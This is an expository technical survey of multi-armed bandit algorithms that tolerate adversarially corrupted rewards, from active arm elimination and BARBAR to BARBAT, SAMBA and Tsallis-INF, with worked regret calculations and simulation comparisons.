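When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no single false reward can be extreme, but a few hundred can still permanently damage a bandit learner. Hedge recovers from an early attack because it keeps receiving every expert's losses. A bandit learner that stops pulling an arm gets no more evidence about it, so it can't detect that stopping was a mistake.

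### How active arm elimination works

Active arm elimination is a standard algorithm for random rewards. It relies on confidence intervals, which are ranges that almost certainly contain an arm's true mean, an approach that Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, applied to bandits. The learner repeats three steps:

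1. Pull every remaining arm once.
2. For each arm, average its n rewards so far and draw an interval that extends √(2 ln T/n) to either side of the average.
3. Drop every arm whose whole interval lies below that of another arm.

According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the chance that any arm's mean ever falls outside its confidence interval is at most 2/T² on clean data. For a million rounds that is at most two in a trillion, so the learner practically never drops the best arm.

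Suppose there are two arms with means of 0.6 and 0.5, and a million rounds. The two intervals separate when the gap of 0.1 exceeds twice the width, which typically takes about 11,050 pulls of each arm. By then the learner's regret is about 1,105. After that it pulls only the better arm, so its regret stops growing.

### A permanent mistake for 265 units of corruption

Now let an adversary replace every reward of the better arm with 0 from the start. The observed averages are 0 and about 0.5, and the intervals separate when

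$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}} < 0.5, \qquad \text{that is, when } n > 442.$$

By then the adversary has set about 442 rewards with a mean of 0.6 to zero, using about 265 units of corruption. The learner drops the better arm around round 884 and loses 0.1 in every later round. Its final regret is about 99,956 out of a maximum of 100,000. The false gap is five times as wide as the true one, so the learner needs only a twenty-fifth as many pulls before it drops an arm.

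A weak adversary can carry out this attack because the arms take turns in a fixed order. If it also raises every reward of the worse arm to 1, about 111 pulls of each arm are enough, and the total corruption needed falls to about 122. A longer game gives little protection, since the corruption needed grows only with ln T. Over a billion rounds, the simpler attack would need about 398 units of corruption instead of 265 and would do a thousand times as much damage.

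The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) never drops an arm and always pulls the one whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. After 111 zeroed rewards, the better arm's interval ends just below 0.5, while the worse arm's interval almost certainly extends above its true mean of 0.5. UCB therefore never returns to the better arm, and the total change to the rewards is only about 67. Some versions slowly widen the interval of a neglected arm, so the adversary must occasionally corrupt more rewards, but in the simulations in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), the total change grew only about as fast as log t.

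Choosing arms at random does not by itself solve the problem. Thompson sampling pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. In *Tsallis-INF*, Zimmert and Seldin (2018) simulated an environment in which the arms' means changed over time while the gaps between them stayed fixed, and Thompson sampling's regret grew almost in proportion to T.

### Wider intervals when the budget is known

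Lykouris and colleagues began with a learner that knows C. Corruption can change the sum of an arm's n rewards by at most C, so it can change their average by at most C/n. If the learner adds C/n to the width of each confidence interval, the interval almost certainly contains the true mean again, whatever the adversary does.

This works well in the two-arm game. With C = 1,000 and no attack, the learner drops the worse arm after about 41,400 pulls of each arm, with a regret of 4,140. An adversary that spends its whole budget making the arms look alike delays the decision to about 54,600 pulls of each, which raises the regret to 5,460.

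The original proof bounds the regret by order (log T + C)/Δ, summed over the inferior arms. Wang and colleagues tightened this to log T/Δ for each inferior arm plus a single term of order KC. The extra width C/n is small compared with the gap after about C/Δ pulls, and each pull of an inferior arm adds Δ to the regret, so the extra width adds only order C per arm. They also showed that the guarantee holds against a strong adversary, because the argument doesn't depend on whether the learner or the adversary moves first.

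However, this protection increases the learner's regret even when nobody attacks. In the example, its regret on clean data is nearly four times that of ordinary elimination. If the adversary's true budget exceeds the value of C that the learner assumed, the learner can still permanently eliminate the best arm.

### A slow copy that sees little of the attack

To avoid this penalty on clean data, Lykouris and colleagues ran two copies of active arm elimination, each with its own averages. In every round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. A weak adversary must choose its corruption before this random draw, so each unit of corruption reaches the slow copy with probability 1/C, and on average at most one of the C units does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the amount that reaches it is at most ln(1/δ) + 3, which is about 7.6 units for δ = 1%. The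 slow copy's confidence intervals therefore need an extra width of order (log T)/n instead of C/n.

The fast copy uses ordinary confidence intervals and has no protection of its own. On clean data it soon finds the best arm, and each inferior arm adds regret of order log T/Δ, as usual. If an attack makes it drop the better arm and keep a worse one, the slow copy eventually corrects the mistake, because the fast copy must drop any arm that the slow copy drops. The fast copy may then have no arms left, in which case the learner plays an arm that the slow copy still has.

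This correction can take a long time. The slow copy needs about log T/Δ² pulls of an inferior arm before dropping it, but it gets a turn only once in C rounds, and with K arms it may pull that arm only once in K turns. Meanwhile, the fast copy may pull the arm in every round. The learner can therefore pull an inferior arm KC times for each pull by the slow copy, which is why the budget multiplies the regret.

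### Layers for every possible budget

When C is unknown, the full algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues prepares for every value at once by running log₂ T copies, or layers, which is about 20 for a million rounds. In each round it chooses layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) and gives the small remaining probability to layer 1. For C = 1,000, layer 10 is chosen about once in 1,024 rounds, so on average less than one unit of corruption reaches it. When any layer drops an arm, all the faster (more frequently chosen) layers drop it too. The first layer slow enough for the actual budget therefore corrects the errors that corruption caused in faster layers, even though the algorithm never identifies which layer that is.

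With probability 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

$$\sum_{a \neq a^\star} \frac{KC\log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log(KT/\delta),$$

where a* is the best arm. On clean data this is about log² T/Δ per inferior arm instead of log T/Δ, since each of the log₂ T layers has to learn separately. Lykouris and colleagues also gave a finer version in which C, in the term for arm a, is the larger of the total corruption of that arm and that of the best arm. If the adversary tampers with only one inferior arm, only that arm's term grows.

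*Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) extends the layered method to continuous sets of arms, such as all prices in a range, where nearby arms have similar mean rewards. Each layer eliminates whole regions instead of single arms.

### Why the layers need a weak adversary

The slow copy is safe only because the adversary can't tell which rounds will use it. In the two-arm game with C = 1,000, a weak adversary must zero the better arm in about 1,000 rounds for each zero that the slow copy receives. Giving the slow copy 442 zeros takes a total corruption of about 265,000.

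A strong adversary zeroes the better arm's reward only when the learner pulls that arm, and it doesn't need to know which copy made the choice. It needs about 265 units of corruption to fool the fast copy and slightly more to fool the slow one, whose intervals are slightly wider. With many layers, it must corrupt each one separately, but running a layer less often doesn't increase the corruption needed to fool it. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that neither the defence of Lykouris and colleagues nor that of Gupta and colleagues works against a strong adversary, because both depend on random pulls.

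### A bound larger than the worst possible regret

Without its logarithmic factors, the corruption term in the bound is KC times the sum of 1/Δ. In the running example with ten arms, C = 1,000 and nine gaps of 0.1, this is 10 × 1,000 × 90 = 900,000. The maximum possible regret is 100,000, so the bound is vacuous. The same is true for any budget above about 111, and for much smaller budgets once the logarithms are included. Smaller gaps worsen the problem, because halving every gap doubles the bound and halves the maximum regret.

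The weakness is partly real. In the two-arm game, the slow copy needs about 22,000 turns to drop the worse arm, but with C = 1,000 it gets only about 1,000 turns in a million rounds. An adversary that uses 265 units of corruption to fool the fast copy therefore causes nearly the maximum regret before the slow copy can correct the mistake.

The full set of layers does better against the same attack than its bound suggests. Layer 4 runs once in 16 rounds, so a weak adversary would need more than 4,000 units to fool it by zeroing rewards. With a budget of 1,000, the adversary can only delay that layer, which drops the worse arm within roughly 400,000 rounds. Regret is then about 40,000, well below the maximum but still about seven times the 5,460 that a learner with wider intervals could guarantee if it knew C.

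### The price of logarithmic regret

Lykouris and colleagues also proved that if a learner has very low regret on clean data, its worst-case regret under corruption must grow at least in proportion to the amount of corruption. Suppose a learner's pseudo-regret is of order log T/Δ on every clean two-arm game. Then for any constant ε between 0 and 1, there is a game with corruption of order T^ε, up to an arbitrarily small change in the exponent, in which the learner's regret is also of that order with constant probability. For ε = 0.9 and a million rounds, T^ε is about 251,000, far above the √T rate that algorithms for fully adversarial rewards achieve.

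The construction comes from Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, who used it for adversarial rewards. It exploits the fact that a learner with logarithmic regret rarely checks an arm that looks bad:

1. Let arm 1 have mean 1/2 − Δ and arm 2 have mean 1/2, for a fixed gap Δ. On this clean game, the learner pulls arm 1 only about log T times.
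2. Divide the rounds between two powers of T into intervals that each end at three times the round where they started. There are order log T such intervals, so in at least one of them the learner pulls arm 1 only a constant number of times on average. Call its first round C.
3. Now make 1/2 + Δ the true mean of arm 1, so that arm 1 is the better arm. In the rounds before C, the adversary lowers its mean to 1/2 − Δ. This uses at most 1 unit of budget per round, and so at most C in total.
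4. From round C on, the rewards are clean. But until round 3C the learner makes so few pulls of arm 1 that, with constant probability, it notices no change and stays with arm 2.

For Δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, a learner that stays with arm 2 gains 100 relative to arm 1 in the first 1,000 rounds, measured in corrupted rewards, and then loses 200 in the next 2,000. The intervals triple in length so that this loss outweighs the earlier gain. The net regret, 100 in this example, is proportional to C. Measured in clean rewards, the regret would be 300.

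The "constant probability" in the theorem can be tiny. With Δ = 1/6, the largest gap the proof allows, an average of ten pulls in the chosen interval reduces the guaranteed probability to about one in two million. The theorem therefore shows how regret must grow in some share of runs, but that share may be too small to matter in practice.

It also applies to realized regret, not pseudo-regret. In runs where the learner notices the change, it can play arm 2 before round C and arm 1 afterwards, which earns more than either arm alone. In pseudo-regret, these gains can offset the losses in other runs, and Auer and Chiang used this to design an algorithm with near-optimal pseudo-regret on both clean and adversarial rewards. If regret is measured on clean rewards, no such construction is needed, because an adversary that hides the better arm for C rounds can already force regret of order C on any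 learner, as in the expert problem.

A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers learners whose clean regret grows faster than log T but more slowly than log² T. Neither version covers the multi-layer algorithm, whose clean regret is of order log² T. The original theorem does cover the two-copy algorithm for known C, and for two arms with a fixed gap that algorithm's regret matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. Because the proof uses only two arms and a fixed gap, it can't show that the budget must be multiplied by K/Δ. Gupta and colleagues soon found an algorithm in which corruption contributes only an additive term to the regret.

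## How did the cost of corruption become an added term instead of a multiplier?

Gupta and colleagues avoided the multi-layer algorithm's slow corrections with an algorithm that never eliminates an arm. They called it BARBAR, for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It divides the game into epochs, stretches of rounds whose lengths grow exponentially, and still samples arms that look bad, but rarely.

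### BARBAR step by step

The algorithm keeps an estimated gap $\hat\Delta(a)$ for each arm, which starts at 1. It also needs a constant λ = 1,024 ln((8K/δ) log₂ T), where δ is the probability of failure that the learner accepts. Epoch m goes like this:

1. Plan $n(a) = \lambda/\hat\Delta(a)^2$ pulls of each arm a. The epoch's length, N_m, is the sum of these numbers.
2. In each of the N_m rounds, pull arm a with probability n(a)/N_m.
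3. Add up the rewards that arm a paid in this epoch and divide by n(a). The result, r(a), is the arm's estimated mean.
4. Subtract $\hat\Delta(a)/16$ from every r(a). The highest result, r*, is a cautious estimate of the best arm's mean.
5. Set the new $\hat\Delta(a)$ to r* − r(a), or to 2^(−m) if that is larger.

An arm with an estimated gap of 1/2 gets 4λ pulls in the next epoch, and one with an estimated gap of 1/8 gets 64λ. Even the worst-looking arm gets about λ pulls in every epoch, so the learner can always discover that it was wrong about an arm. The lower limit in step 5 caps each arm at λ4^m pulls in the next epoch.

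Step 3 uses only rewards from the current epoch. This wastes clean data from earlier epochs, but it also removes false rewards from the averages when each epoch ends.

### How far corruption shifts an estimate

Suppose the adversary spends C_m of its budget in epoch m. A weak adversary can't time its corruption to the learner's pulls, so on average a share n(a)/N_m of the corruption falls in rounds when the learner pulls arm a. Dividing by n(a) in step 3 leaves an error of C_m/N_m, which is the same for rarely and frequently sampled arms. Allowing for chance, Gupta and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate in every epoch satisfies

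$$|r(a) - \mu(a)| \le \frac{2C_m}{N_m} + \frac{\hat\Delta(a)}{16},$$

where μ(a) is the arm's true mean and $\hat\Delta(a)$ is the estimated gap from the previous epoch. The second term is ordinary sampling error. The factor of 1,024 in λ equals 4 × 16², which is what keeps this error down to a sixteenth of the old gap.

In the running example, with δ = 0.05, λ is about 10,600 and the first epoch lasts about 106,000 rounds. If the adversary uses its whole budget of 1,000 in that epoch, it shifts an estimate by at most 0.019, a fifth of the true gap. A strong adversary could corrupt only the rounds when the learner pulls one particular arm and shift that arm's estimate by about 0.094, nearly the whole gap.

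Corruption can still affect later epochs indirectly, because the old estimated gaps determine how often the learner samples each arm and how much it subtracts in step 4. In the proof, this effect shrinks by a factor of 8 per epoch while the maximum number of pulls of an arm grows by a factor of 4, so the potential damage halves each epoch. Since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … is finite, the total damage through any one arm is of order C.

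Adding this up over K arms gives the term KC. The average regret is of order

$$KC + \sum_{a\neq a^\star}\frac{\log^2(KT)}{\Delta(a)}.$$

With ten arms and C = 1,000, the corruption term is 10,000, compared with 900,000 for the multi-layer algorithm.

The constants are too large for the bound to help in this example. BARBAR samples all the arms evenly while the estimated gaps stay at their lower limit. With gaps of 0.1, this lasts for the first four epochs, or about nine million rounds. In a game of one million rounds, it would never favour the best arm, and its regret would be about 90,000, the same as choosing arms at random. Implementations therefore use a much smaller λ, for which the proof does not hold.

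### Why BARBAR really does pay for every arm

Gupta and colleagues also gave an example in which BARBAR's regret is of order KC, so a better proof could not remove the factor K. In this example, the adversary makes the next epoch much longer than it should be.

Suppose the first of ten arms always pays 1 and the others always pay 0. To keep the numbers small, let λ be 12. In epoch 5, the learner plans 3,072 pulls of the first arm and about 14 of each of the others, so the epoch lasts about 3,200 rounds. The adversary sets the first arm's reward to 0 throughout, using about 3,200 units of corruption. All ten arms now look the same, and every estimated gap falls to the minimum of 1/32. In epoch 6, the learner plans 12 × 1,024 = 12,288 pulls of every arm. The epoch lasts about 123,000 rounds, compared with 12,400 without corruption, and the nine bad arms together cause a regret of about 110,600,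 almost 35 times the amount of corruption.

Gupta and colleagues could remove the factor K in several special cases, such as when the learner knows either C, the smallest gap, or the best arm's mean. In the last case, they also prevented each estimated gap from falling by more than half per epoch. They left open whether an algorithm without such knowledge could remove the factor.

### Limiting the growth of epochs

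Two papers made the cost of corruption an added term, using algorithms similar to BARBAR. *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Liu, Li and Li, 2021) gives a bound for a single learner of order C + K/Δ up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the smallest gap. *Simple Combinatorial Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits* (Xu and Li, 2021) presents CBARBAR, which uses the halving rule without knowing the best arm's mean and gives some extra pulls to the arm that currently looks best. Each epoch is then at most four times as long as the last.

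This limit is enough to remove K:

1. To make an arm with gap Δ look less than half as bad as it is, the adversary must spend at least ΔN/8 in an epoch of N rounds.
2. The next epoch has at most 4N rounds, so pulls of such arms cost at most 4NΔ in total, however many arms there are.
3. The loss is therefore at most 32 times what the adversary spent.

In the example with λ = 12, the halving rule would let the planned pulls of each bad arm rise only from about 14 to about 55, rather than to 12,288. The bound for CBARBAR is of order C plus the sum of log(KT) log T/Δ(a).

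Xu and Li tested CBARBAR over ten million rounds with λ = 12. The simulated adversary swapped the means of the best arm and the others, either from the start or whenever the learner was pulling the best arm often. Xu and Li recorded the worse of the two results. With ten arms, regret was 6,967 on clean data and 60,262 with a corruption budget of 30,000, an increase of about 1.8 per unit of corruption. With 100 arms and a wider gap, the increase was about 2.2 per unit. The regret added per unit of corruption thus hardly changed with ten times as many arms, as the theory predicts.

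They also ran Tsallis-INF, an FTRL method. With ten arms, its regret was 395 on clean data and 62,167 with the budget of 30,000. CBARBAR's regret was therefore much higher on clean data and not much lower under attack. But CBARBAR was faster, taking 2.2 seconds, compared with 6.3 for Tsallis-INF with ten arms and 41.3 with 100.

### BARBAT fixes the schedule in advance

*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) introduces BARBAT ("Bad Arms get Recourse, Best Arm gets Trust"), an algorithm whose epoch lengths the adversary cannot affect. The paper presents BARBAT as the solution to the open question, although the 2021 algorithms had already removed the factor of K. BARBAT differs from BARBAR in three main ways.

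First, epoch m always has $K\lambda_m 4^{m-1}$ rounds, whatever rewards the learner sees. This is long enough even if every arm needs the maximum number of pulls. Each epoch is between 4 and 14/3 times as long as the one before.

Second, the arm with the highest average in the previous epoch gets all the pulls not assigned to other arms. If this is the best arm, the extra pulls add no regret. If it isn't, they can add as much as about $16K\lambda_m/\Delta$ of regret in an epoch, where Δ is the smallest gap. On clean data, a suboptimal arm should get the extra pulls only in the first log₂(8/Δ) or so epochs, about six in the running example, because after that the estimates are accurate enough to identify the best arm.

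Third, the accepted probability of failure, δ_m, shrinks from epoch to epoch. An epoch of N_m rounds adds at most N_m to the regret, so a failure probability of 1/N_m limits the expected regret from failure to about 1. Early epochs are short, so their failure probability can be higher, which allows a smaller λ_m when the learner is most likely to favour the wrong arm. The extra regret from those epochs then does not grow with T, and the learner does not need T as an input.

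The average regret is of order

$$C + \sum_{\Delta(a)>0}\frac{\log T\,\log(KT)}{\Delta(a)} + \frac{K\log(1/\Delta)\log(K/\Delta)}{\Delta}.$$

In the running example, removing K cuts the corruption term from 10,000 to 1,000. The total shrinks by a much smaller proportion, because the middle term is about 20,000 even without its constant. The proof also multiplies C by 2,880, which gives 2.88 million for a budget of 1,000, although regret cannot exceed 100,000. BARBAT's first epoch is shorter than BARBAR's, at about 39,000 rounds, but BARBAT would also sample the ten arms evenly for all million rounds.

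Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, independently used preset epoch lengths and also reduced the corruption term to order C. They kept one failure probability for the whole game, and their other term is of order K log² T/Δ, which treats every arm as if it had the smallest gap, Δ. For example, if one of ten arms has a gap of 0.01 and eight have gaps of 0.5, K/Δ is 1,000 but the sum of 1/Δ(a) is only 116. Their constants are larger still, and with one learner and ten arms, the first epoch would last about 1.7 billion rounds.

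### Batches and teams

A fixed schedule is useful when the learner can't react after every round. In a batched game, the learner sees no rewards until a batch of rounds ends, as when a shop updates its recommendations nightly. Hu and Chen adapted BARBAT by making each epoch one batch. To fit a million rounds into five batches, each epoch must be ten times as long as the last, instead of about four times. A misleading epoch therefore affects more later rounds for the same amount of corruption.

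For M batches, where M is at most log T, the corruption term is of order $C\,T^{1/(M+3)}$, or about 5,600 for five batches. The terms for clean data increase more, by a factor of $T^{4/(M+3)}$, which is 1,000 for five batches and makes the bound vacuous in the running example. With about log T batches, or 20 for a million rounds, both factors become constants and the algorithm is essentially BARBAT.

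Hu and Chen also give a lower bound for batches whose end points the learner sets in advance:

$$T^{1/M}\big(K + C^{\,1-1/M}\big).$$

For five batches this is about 4,100, ignoring constants. They think the lower bound is nearly tight and leave open how to reach it with few batches.

In the multi-agent game, V agents face the same arms and share what they learn, and C is the total corruption of all their rewards. In Hu and Chen's version, each agent plays a share 1/V of every epoch, with the same probabilities as the others, and then broadcasts its total reward for each arm. The combined data are as good as those of a single agent that played the whole epoch. The corruption term in the regret is of order C/V per agent, and so of order C for the team. In Liu, Li and Li's algorithm, the team's corruption term is VC. With ten agents and C = 1,000, the team's term is 1,000 in Hu and Chen's version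 and 10,000 in Liu, Li and Li's. Each of Hu and Chen's agents needs only about log(VT) broadcasts over T rounds, or 23 for ten agents and a million rounds.

Sharing is harder when the agents have different arms, as when shops in different countries may sell different products. Ghaffari and colleagues proved a corruption term of order (L/L_min)C for this case, where L is the number of agents and L_min is the smallest number of agents that have any given arm. If there are 20 agents and the least widely available product can be sold by only two, (L/L_min)C is 10C. If all agents have the same arms, L_min equals L and the term is of order C, as in Hu and Chen's bound.

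### Adjusting probabilities instead of estimating gaps

BARBAR and its successors have regret that grows as log² T instead of log T on clean data because they test every arm about log T times in each of about log T epochs. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* removes one of the logarithms by using SAMBA, an algorithm without epochs that Walton and Denisov designed for clean rewards. SAMBA is a policy-gradient method, meaning it directly adjusts the probabilities of its choices after each reward.

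SAMBA stores only a probability p(a) for each arm. The arm with the highest probability is the leader. After a reward R, the update depends on which arm paid it:

- If it was an arm a other than the leader, p(a) rises by αp(a)R, where α is a fixed step size.
- If it was the leader, the probability of every other arm a falls by αp(a)²R/p(leader).

The leader gets the remaining probability. On average, p(a) changes by αp(a)² times the amount by which arm a's mean exceeds the leader's, so arms better than the leader gain probability and worse ones lose it.

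When the best arm leads, a clean round lowers the probability of choosing an inferior arm by at least αΔp(a)² on average, while corruption of size c can raise it by up to 2αc·p(a)². Undoing the corruption should therefore take on the order of c/Δ rounds, and the paper proves an upper bound of 4c/Δ. Over the whole game, the regret is at most of order (K log T + C)/Δ.

In the running example, SAMBA's corruption term, C/Δ, is 10,000, the same as BARBAR's KC. It is smaller than BARBAR's only if the smallest gap, Δ, is larger than 1/K. The paper calls the bound asymptotically optimal, but this treats the gap as a constant, since the lower bound is of order C, not C/Δ.

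SAMBA also requires a step size α below Δ/(μ* − Δ), where μ* is the best arm's mean, so the learner must know something about the gap. BARBAR and BARBAT don't require this. If μ* is 0.6 and Δ is 0.1, α must be below 0.2. A smaller step is safer but slower, because the clean part of the bound, K log T/(αΔ), grows as α shrinks. It is at least 6,900 in this case.

The paper compares SAMBA with the two-copy algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, BARBAR, CBARBAR and a mirror-descent method. The main simulations had 100,000 rounds, nine arms with means from 0.1 to 0.9, and corruption budgets of up to 5,000. The adversary used its budget at the start, on alternate rounds at the start, in one block a quarter of the way through, or at random early on. SAMBA had the lowest regret in most settings, though its advantage shrank as the budget grew. SAMBA took 2.3 seconds per run, BARBAR took 0.7, and the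 mirror-descent method took about 1,730. The mirror-descent method's long running time is probably due as much to the implementation as to the method, since Xu and Li's code ran Tsallis-INF for a hundred times as many rounds in 6.3 seconds.

Another test used a budget of 3,000 in one block and varied the number of arms:

| Algorithm | 6 arms | 10 arms | 30 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMBA | 630 | 1,055 | 3,534 |
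| BARBAR | 2,011 | 3,599 | 10,696 |
| CBARBAR | 4,189 | 6,285 | 14,644 |
| Mirror descent | 2,038 | 3,323 | 10,189 |

BARBAR did better than CBARBAR for five of the six numbers of arms tested, even though its bound is worse. The timing of all these attacks didn't depend on the learner's behaviour, whereas the attack that makes BARBAR incur KC regret must corrupt exactly one epoch. The simulations therefore don't test the weakness that CBARBAR and BARBAT fix, or how SAMBA would perform against an adversary that adapts to its probabilities.

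## Can one algorithm handle clean, corrupted and fully adversarial rewards?

BARBAR and its successors work only when most rewards are random. Their bounds are vacuous if an adversary chooses every reward, whereas Exp3 still keeps its regret on the observed rewards near √(KT). But Exp3 has higher regret than necessary on clean data. In 2012, Bubeck and Slivkins asked whether one algorithm could be optimal for both random and adversarial rewards without being told which it would receive, a property called "best of both worlds". Their own algorithm started by assuming random rewards and switched permanently to an adversarial mode if the data looked inconsistent with that assumption. Tsallis-INF, which Zimmert and Seldin published in 2019 (journal version 2021), was the first to reach the optimal rates in both cases. It never switches modes, and the same proof covers corrupted rewards.

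### Estimating losses that the learner did not see

Tsallis-INF is a form of FTRL, so it needs every arm's total past loss, but a bandit learner sees only one loss per round. It fills the gaps with importance-weighted estimates. If the learner pulls arm a with probability $p_t(a)$, the estimated loss is

$$\hat\ell_t(a) = \begin{cases} \ell_t(a)/p_t(a) & \text{if the learner pulled } a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

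The estimate equals the true loss on average, regardless of how the losses are generated, as long as the adversary fixes them before the learner draws an arm. The guarantees below therefore hold only against weak adversaries.

In round t, the learner chooses the probabilities that minimize

$$\sum_a p(a)\,\hat L_{t-1}(a) \;-\; \frac{4}{\eta_t}\sum_a \sqrt{p(a)}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{\sqrt t},$$

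where $\hat L_{t-1}(a)$ is the arm's total estimated loss so far. The sum of square roots is 1 if one arm has all the probability and √K if all arms have the same, so the second term favours spreading out. Apart from constants, it is the Tsallis entropy of power 1/2. (Power 1 gives the ordinary entropy that Hedge uses.) The solution is

$$p_t(a) = \frac{4}{\eta_t^2\,\big(\hat L_{t-1}(a) - x\big)^2},$$

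where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no simple formula for x, but a few steps of Newton's method find it.

On clean data, an arm with gap Δ trails the best arm by about Δt after t rounds, so the learner pulls it with probability about 1/(Δ²t), or about 0.1% in round 100,000 of the running example. Over T rounds the learner pulls the arm about log T/Δ² times, which gives the ideal regret of log T/Δ. Hedge's exponential formula with its usual shrinking step would make the probability about 10⁻²¹ in that round, and the learner would never check the arm again. Other powers of the Tsallis entropy can also produce the right rate, but only if the penalty for each arm depends on its gap, which the learner doesn't know.

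At these probabilities, the estimates are so noisy that the standard deviation of an arm's estimated deficit is about as large as the deficit itself. Earlier algorithms that tried to measure the gaps from such estimates had to explore more, and their regret grew as log² T or log³ T. Zimmert and Seldin's proof avoids this problem because it never estimates a gap.

### An inequality that covers all three cases

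Let R be the average regret on the observed losses, corrupted or not. Zimmert and Seldin consider every environment in which, at the end of the game,

$$R \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a \Delta(a)\,p_t(a) \;-\; C'$$

on average, for some gaps Δ(a) and some constant C′. They call this the adversarial regime with a self-bounding constraint. For clean random losses, the two sides are equal with C′ = 0. For corrupted ones, the double sum is the clean regret, which differs from the observed regret by at most 2C, so the inequality holds with C′ = 2C. It also holds for any losses at all if C′ = 2T, because the regret is at least −T and the double sum is at most T.

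C′ is also 0 when all the arms' mean losses rise and fall together while the gaps stay fixed, as when every ad gets fewer clicks at night. Zimmert and Seldin simulated this setting by switching the best arm's mean loss between 0 and 1 − Δ and the others' between Δ and 1. Thompson sampling and UCB both did badly. They rely on plain averages, so an arm they last pulled in a low-loss phase can look better than the best arm, whose average includes the high-loss phases. The shifts hardly affected Tsallis-INF. On clean data, its better version came a close second to Thompson sampling.

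### Deriving the bound

The proof uses the same self-bounding idea as the one for Hedge, with a multiplier λ that balances the cost of corruption against the cost of learning:

1. The usual analysis of FTRL limits the regret by two costs, one for reacting to noisy estimates and one for keeping the choices spread out. With a step proportional to 1/√t, both take the same form. Leaving out constants and smaller terms,

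$$R \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a\ne a^\star}\sqrt{\frac{p_t(a)}{t}}.$$

2. For any λ between 0 and 1, write R as (1 + λ)R − λR. Apply step 1 to the first part and the self-bounding inequality to the second. Since 1 + λ is at most 2,

$$R \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a\ne a^\star}\Big(2\sqrt{\frac{p_t(a)}{t}} - \lambda\Delta(a)\,p_t(a)\Big) + 2\lambda C.$$

3. The expression in brackets is largest when $p_t(a) = 1/(\lambda^2\Delta(a)^2 t)$, where it equals $1/(\lambda\Delta(a)t)$. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T, so

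$$R \le \frac{L}{\lambda} + 2\lambda C, \qquad L = \sum_{a\neq a^\star}\frac{\log T}{\Delta(a)}.$$

4. If 2C is at most L, setting λ = 1 gives L + 2C. Otherwise, setting λ = √(L/2C) gives 2√(2CL).

The regret is therefore of order

$$L + \sqrt{CL}.$$

The multiplier λ appears only in the proof, so the learner doesn't need to know C, the gaps or T. Step 1 also covers fully adversarial losses. The square roots of K probabilities add up to at most √K, and the sum of 1/√t is at most 2√T, which together give a bound of 2√(KT). *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (Lee and Orabona, 2025) gives a shorter proof of the results for clean and adversarial losses.

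In the running example, L is 1,243 and the corruption term √(CL) is about 1,115 before constants. This term applies to regret measured on the corrupted rewards. Regret on the clean rewards can be higher by up to 2C, or 2,000, so its corruption term is of order C, as in BARBAT's bound.

Zimmert and Seldin reduced the constants by measuring losses from 1/2 instead of 0. When an arm's probability is not too small, they subtract 1/2 from the observed loss, divide by the probability, then add 1/2 back. The estimates keep the same average but vary less. For small gaps, this brings the main term on clean data within a factor of two of the best any algorithm can achieve in the long run.

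With all constants included, their theorem bounds the regret in the example by about 7,400 on the corrupted rewards, and therefore by about 9,400 on the clean ones, while the proven bounds for BARBAR and BARBAT are vacuous here. But more than half of the 7,400 comes from a 28K log T term unrelated to corruption. The bound for fully adversarial rewards is about 7,700, so in a game of this length the analysis of corruption improves little on the worst case.

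### How much room for improvement is left

Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, proved a smaller bound for the same algorithm. If S is the sum of 1/Δ(a) over the inferior arms, their corruption term is of order

$$\sqrt{C S\,\log\frac{(K-1)T}{C S}}.$$

In the example S is 90, so the logarithm falls from 13.8 to 4.6 and the corruption term from 1,115 to about 644. The original bound can be improved because it is loose in the early rounds. Until about round 1,450, the worst-case probabilities of the nine inferior arms in step 3 add up to more than 1, which real probabilities cannot do, and these rounds account for more than half of log T. The new bound also matches the adversarial one when corruption is high, since the corruption term in the example rises to about √(KT) as C approaches 100,000 and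 then stops growing. With all the constants included, the new theorem limits the regret for C = 1,000 to about 7,070, only slightly less than the original 7,400.

Ito proved that no bandit algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

$$\min\Big\{\frac{K}{\Delta} + \sqrt{\frac{CK}{\Delta}},\ \sqrt{KT}\Big\}.$$

The attack shrinks the gap, as in the expert problem. In the example, the adversary lowers it from 0.1 to about 0.032 for 10,000 rounds, using about 680 units of its budget. Finding the best of ten arms at the smaller gap takes about K/0.032² = 10,000 rounds, as long as the attack lasts, and the learner loses about 316. The lower bound lacks the factor of log T that multiplies K/Δ in Zimmert and Seldin's bound. Ito conjectures that Zimmert and Seldin's bound is the best possible, at least for algorithms that do well on every clean game.

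Milder corruption might add less than √(CL) to the regret. In a model by Seldin and Slivkins, the adversary may have altered at most a fraction Δ/4 of each arm's observations at any point, which can at most halve the gap. Ito's attack is impossible in this model. An earlier algorithm, EXP3++, keeps its regret polylogarithmic (a power of log T) in this model even though the total corruption grows in proportion to T. Whether Tsallis-INF does too is an open question.

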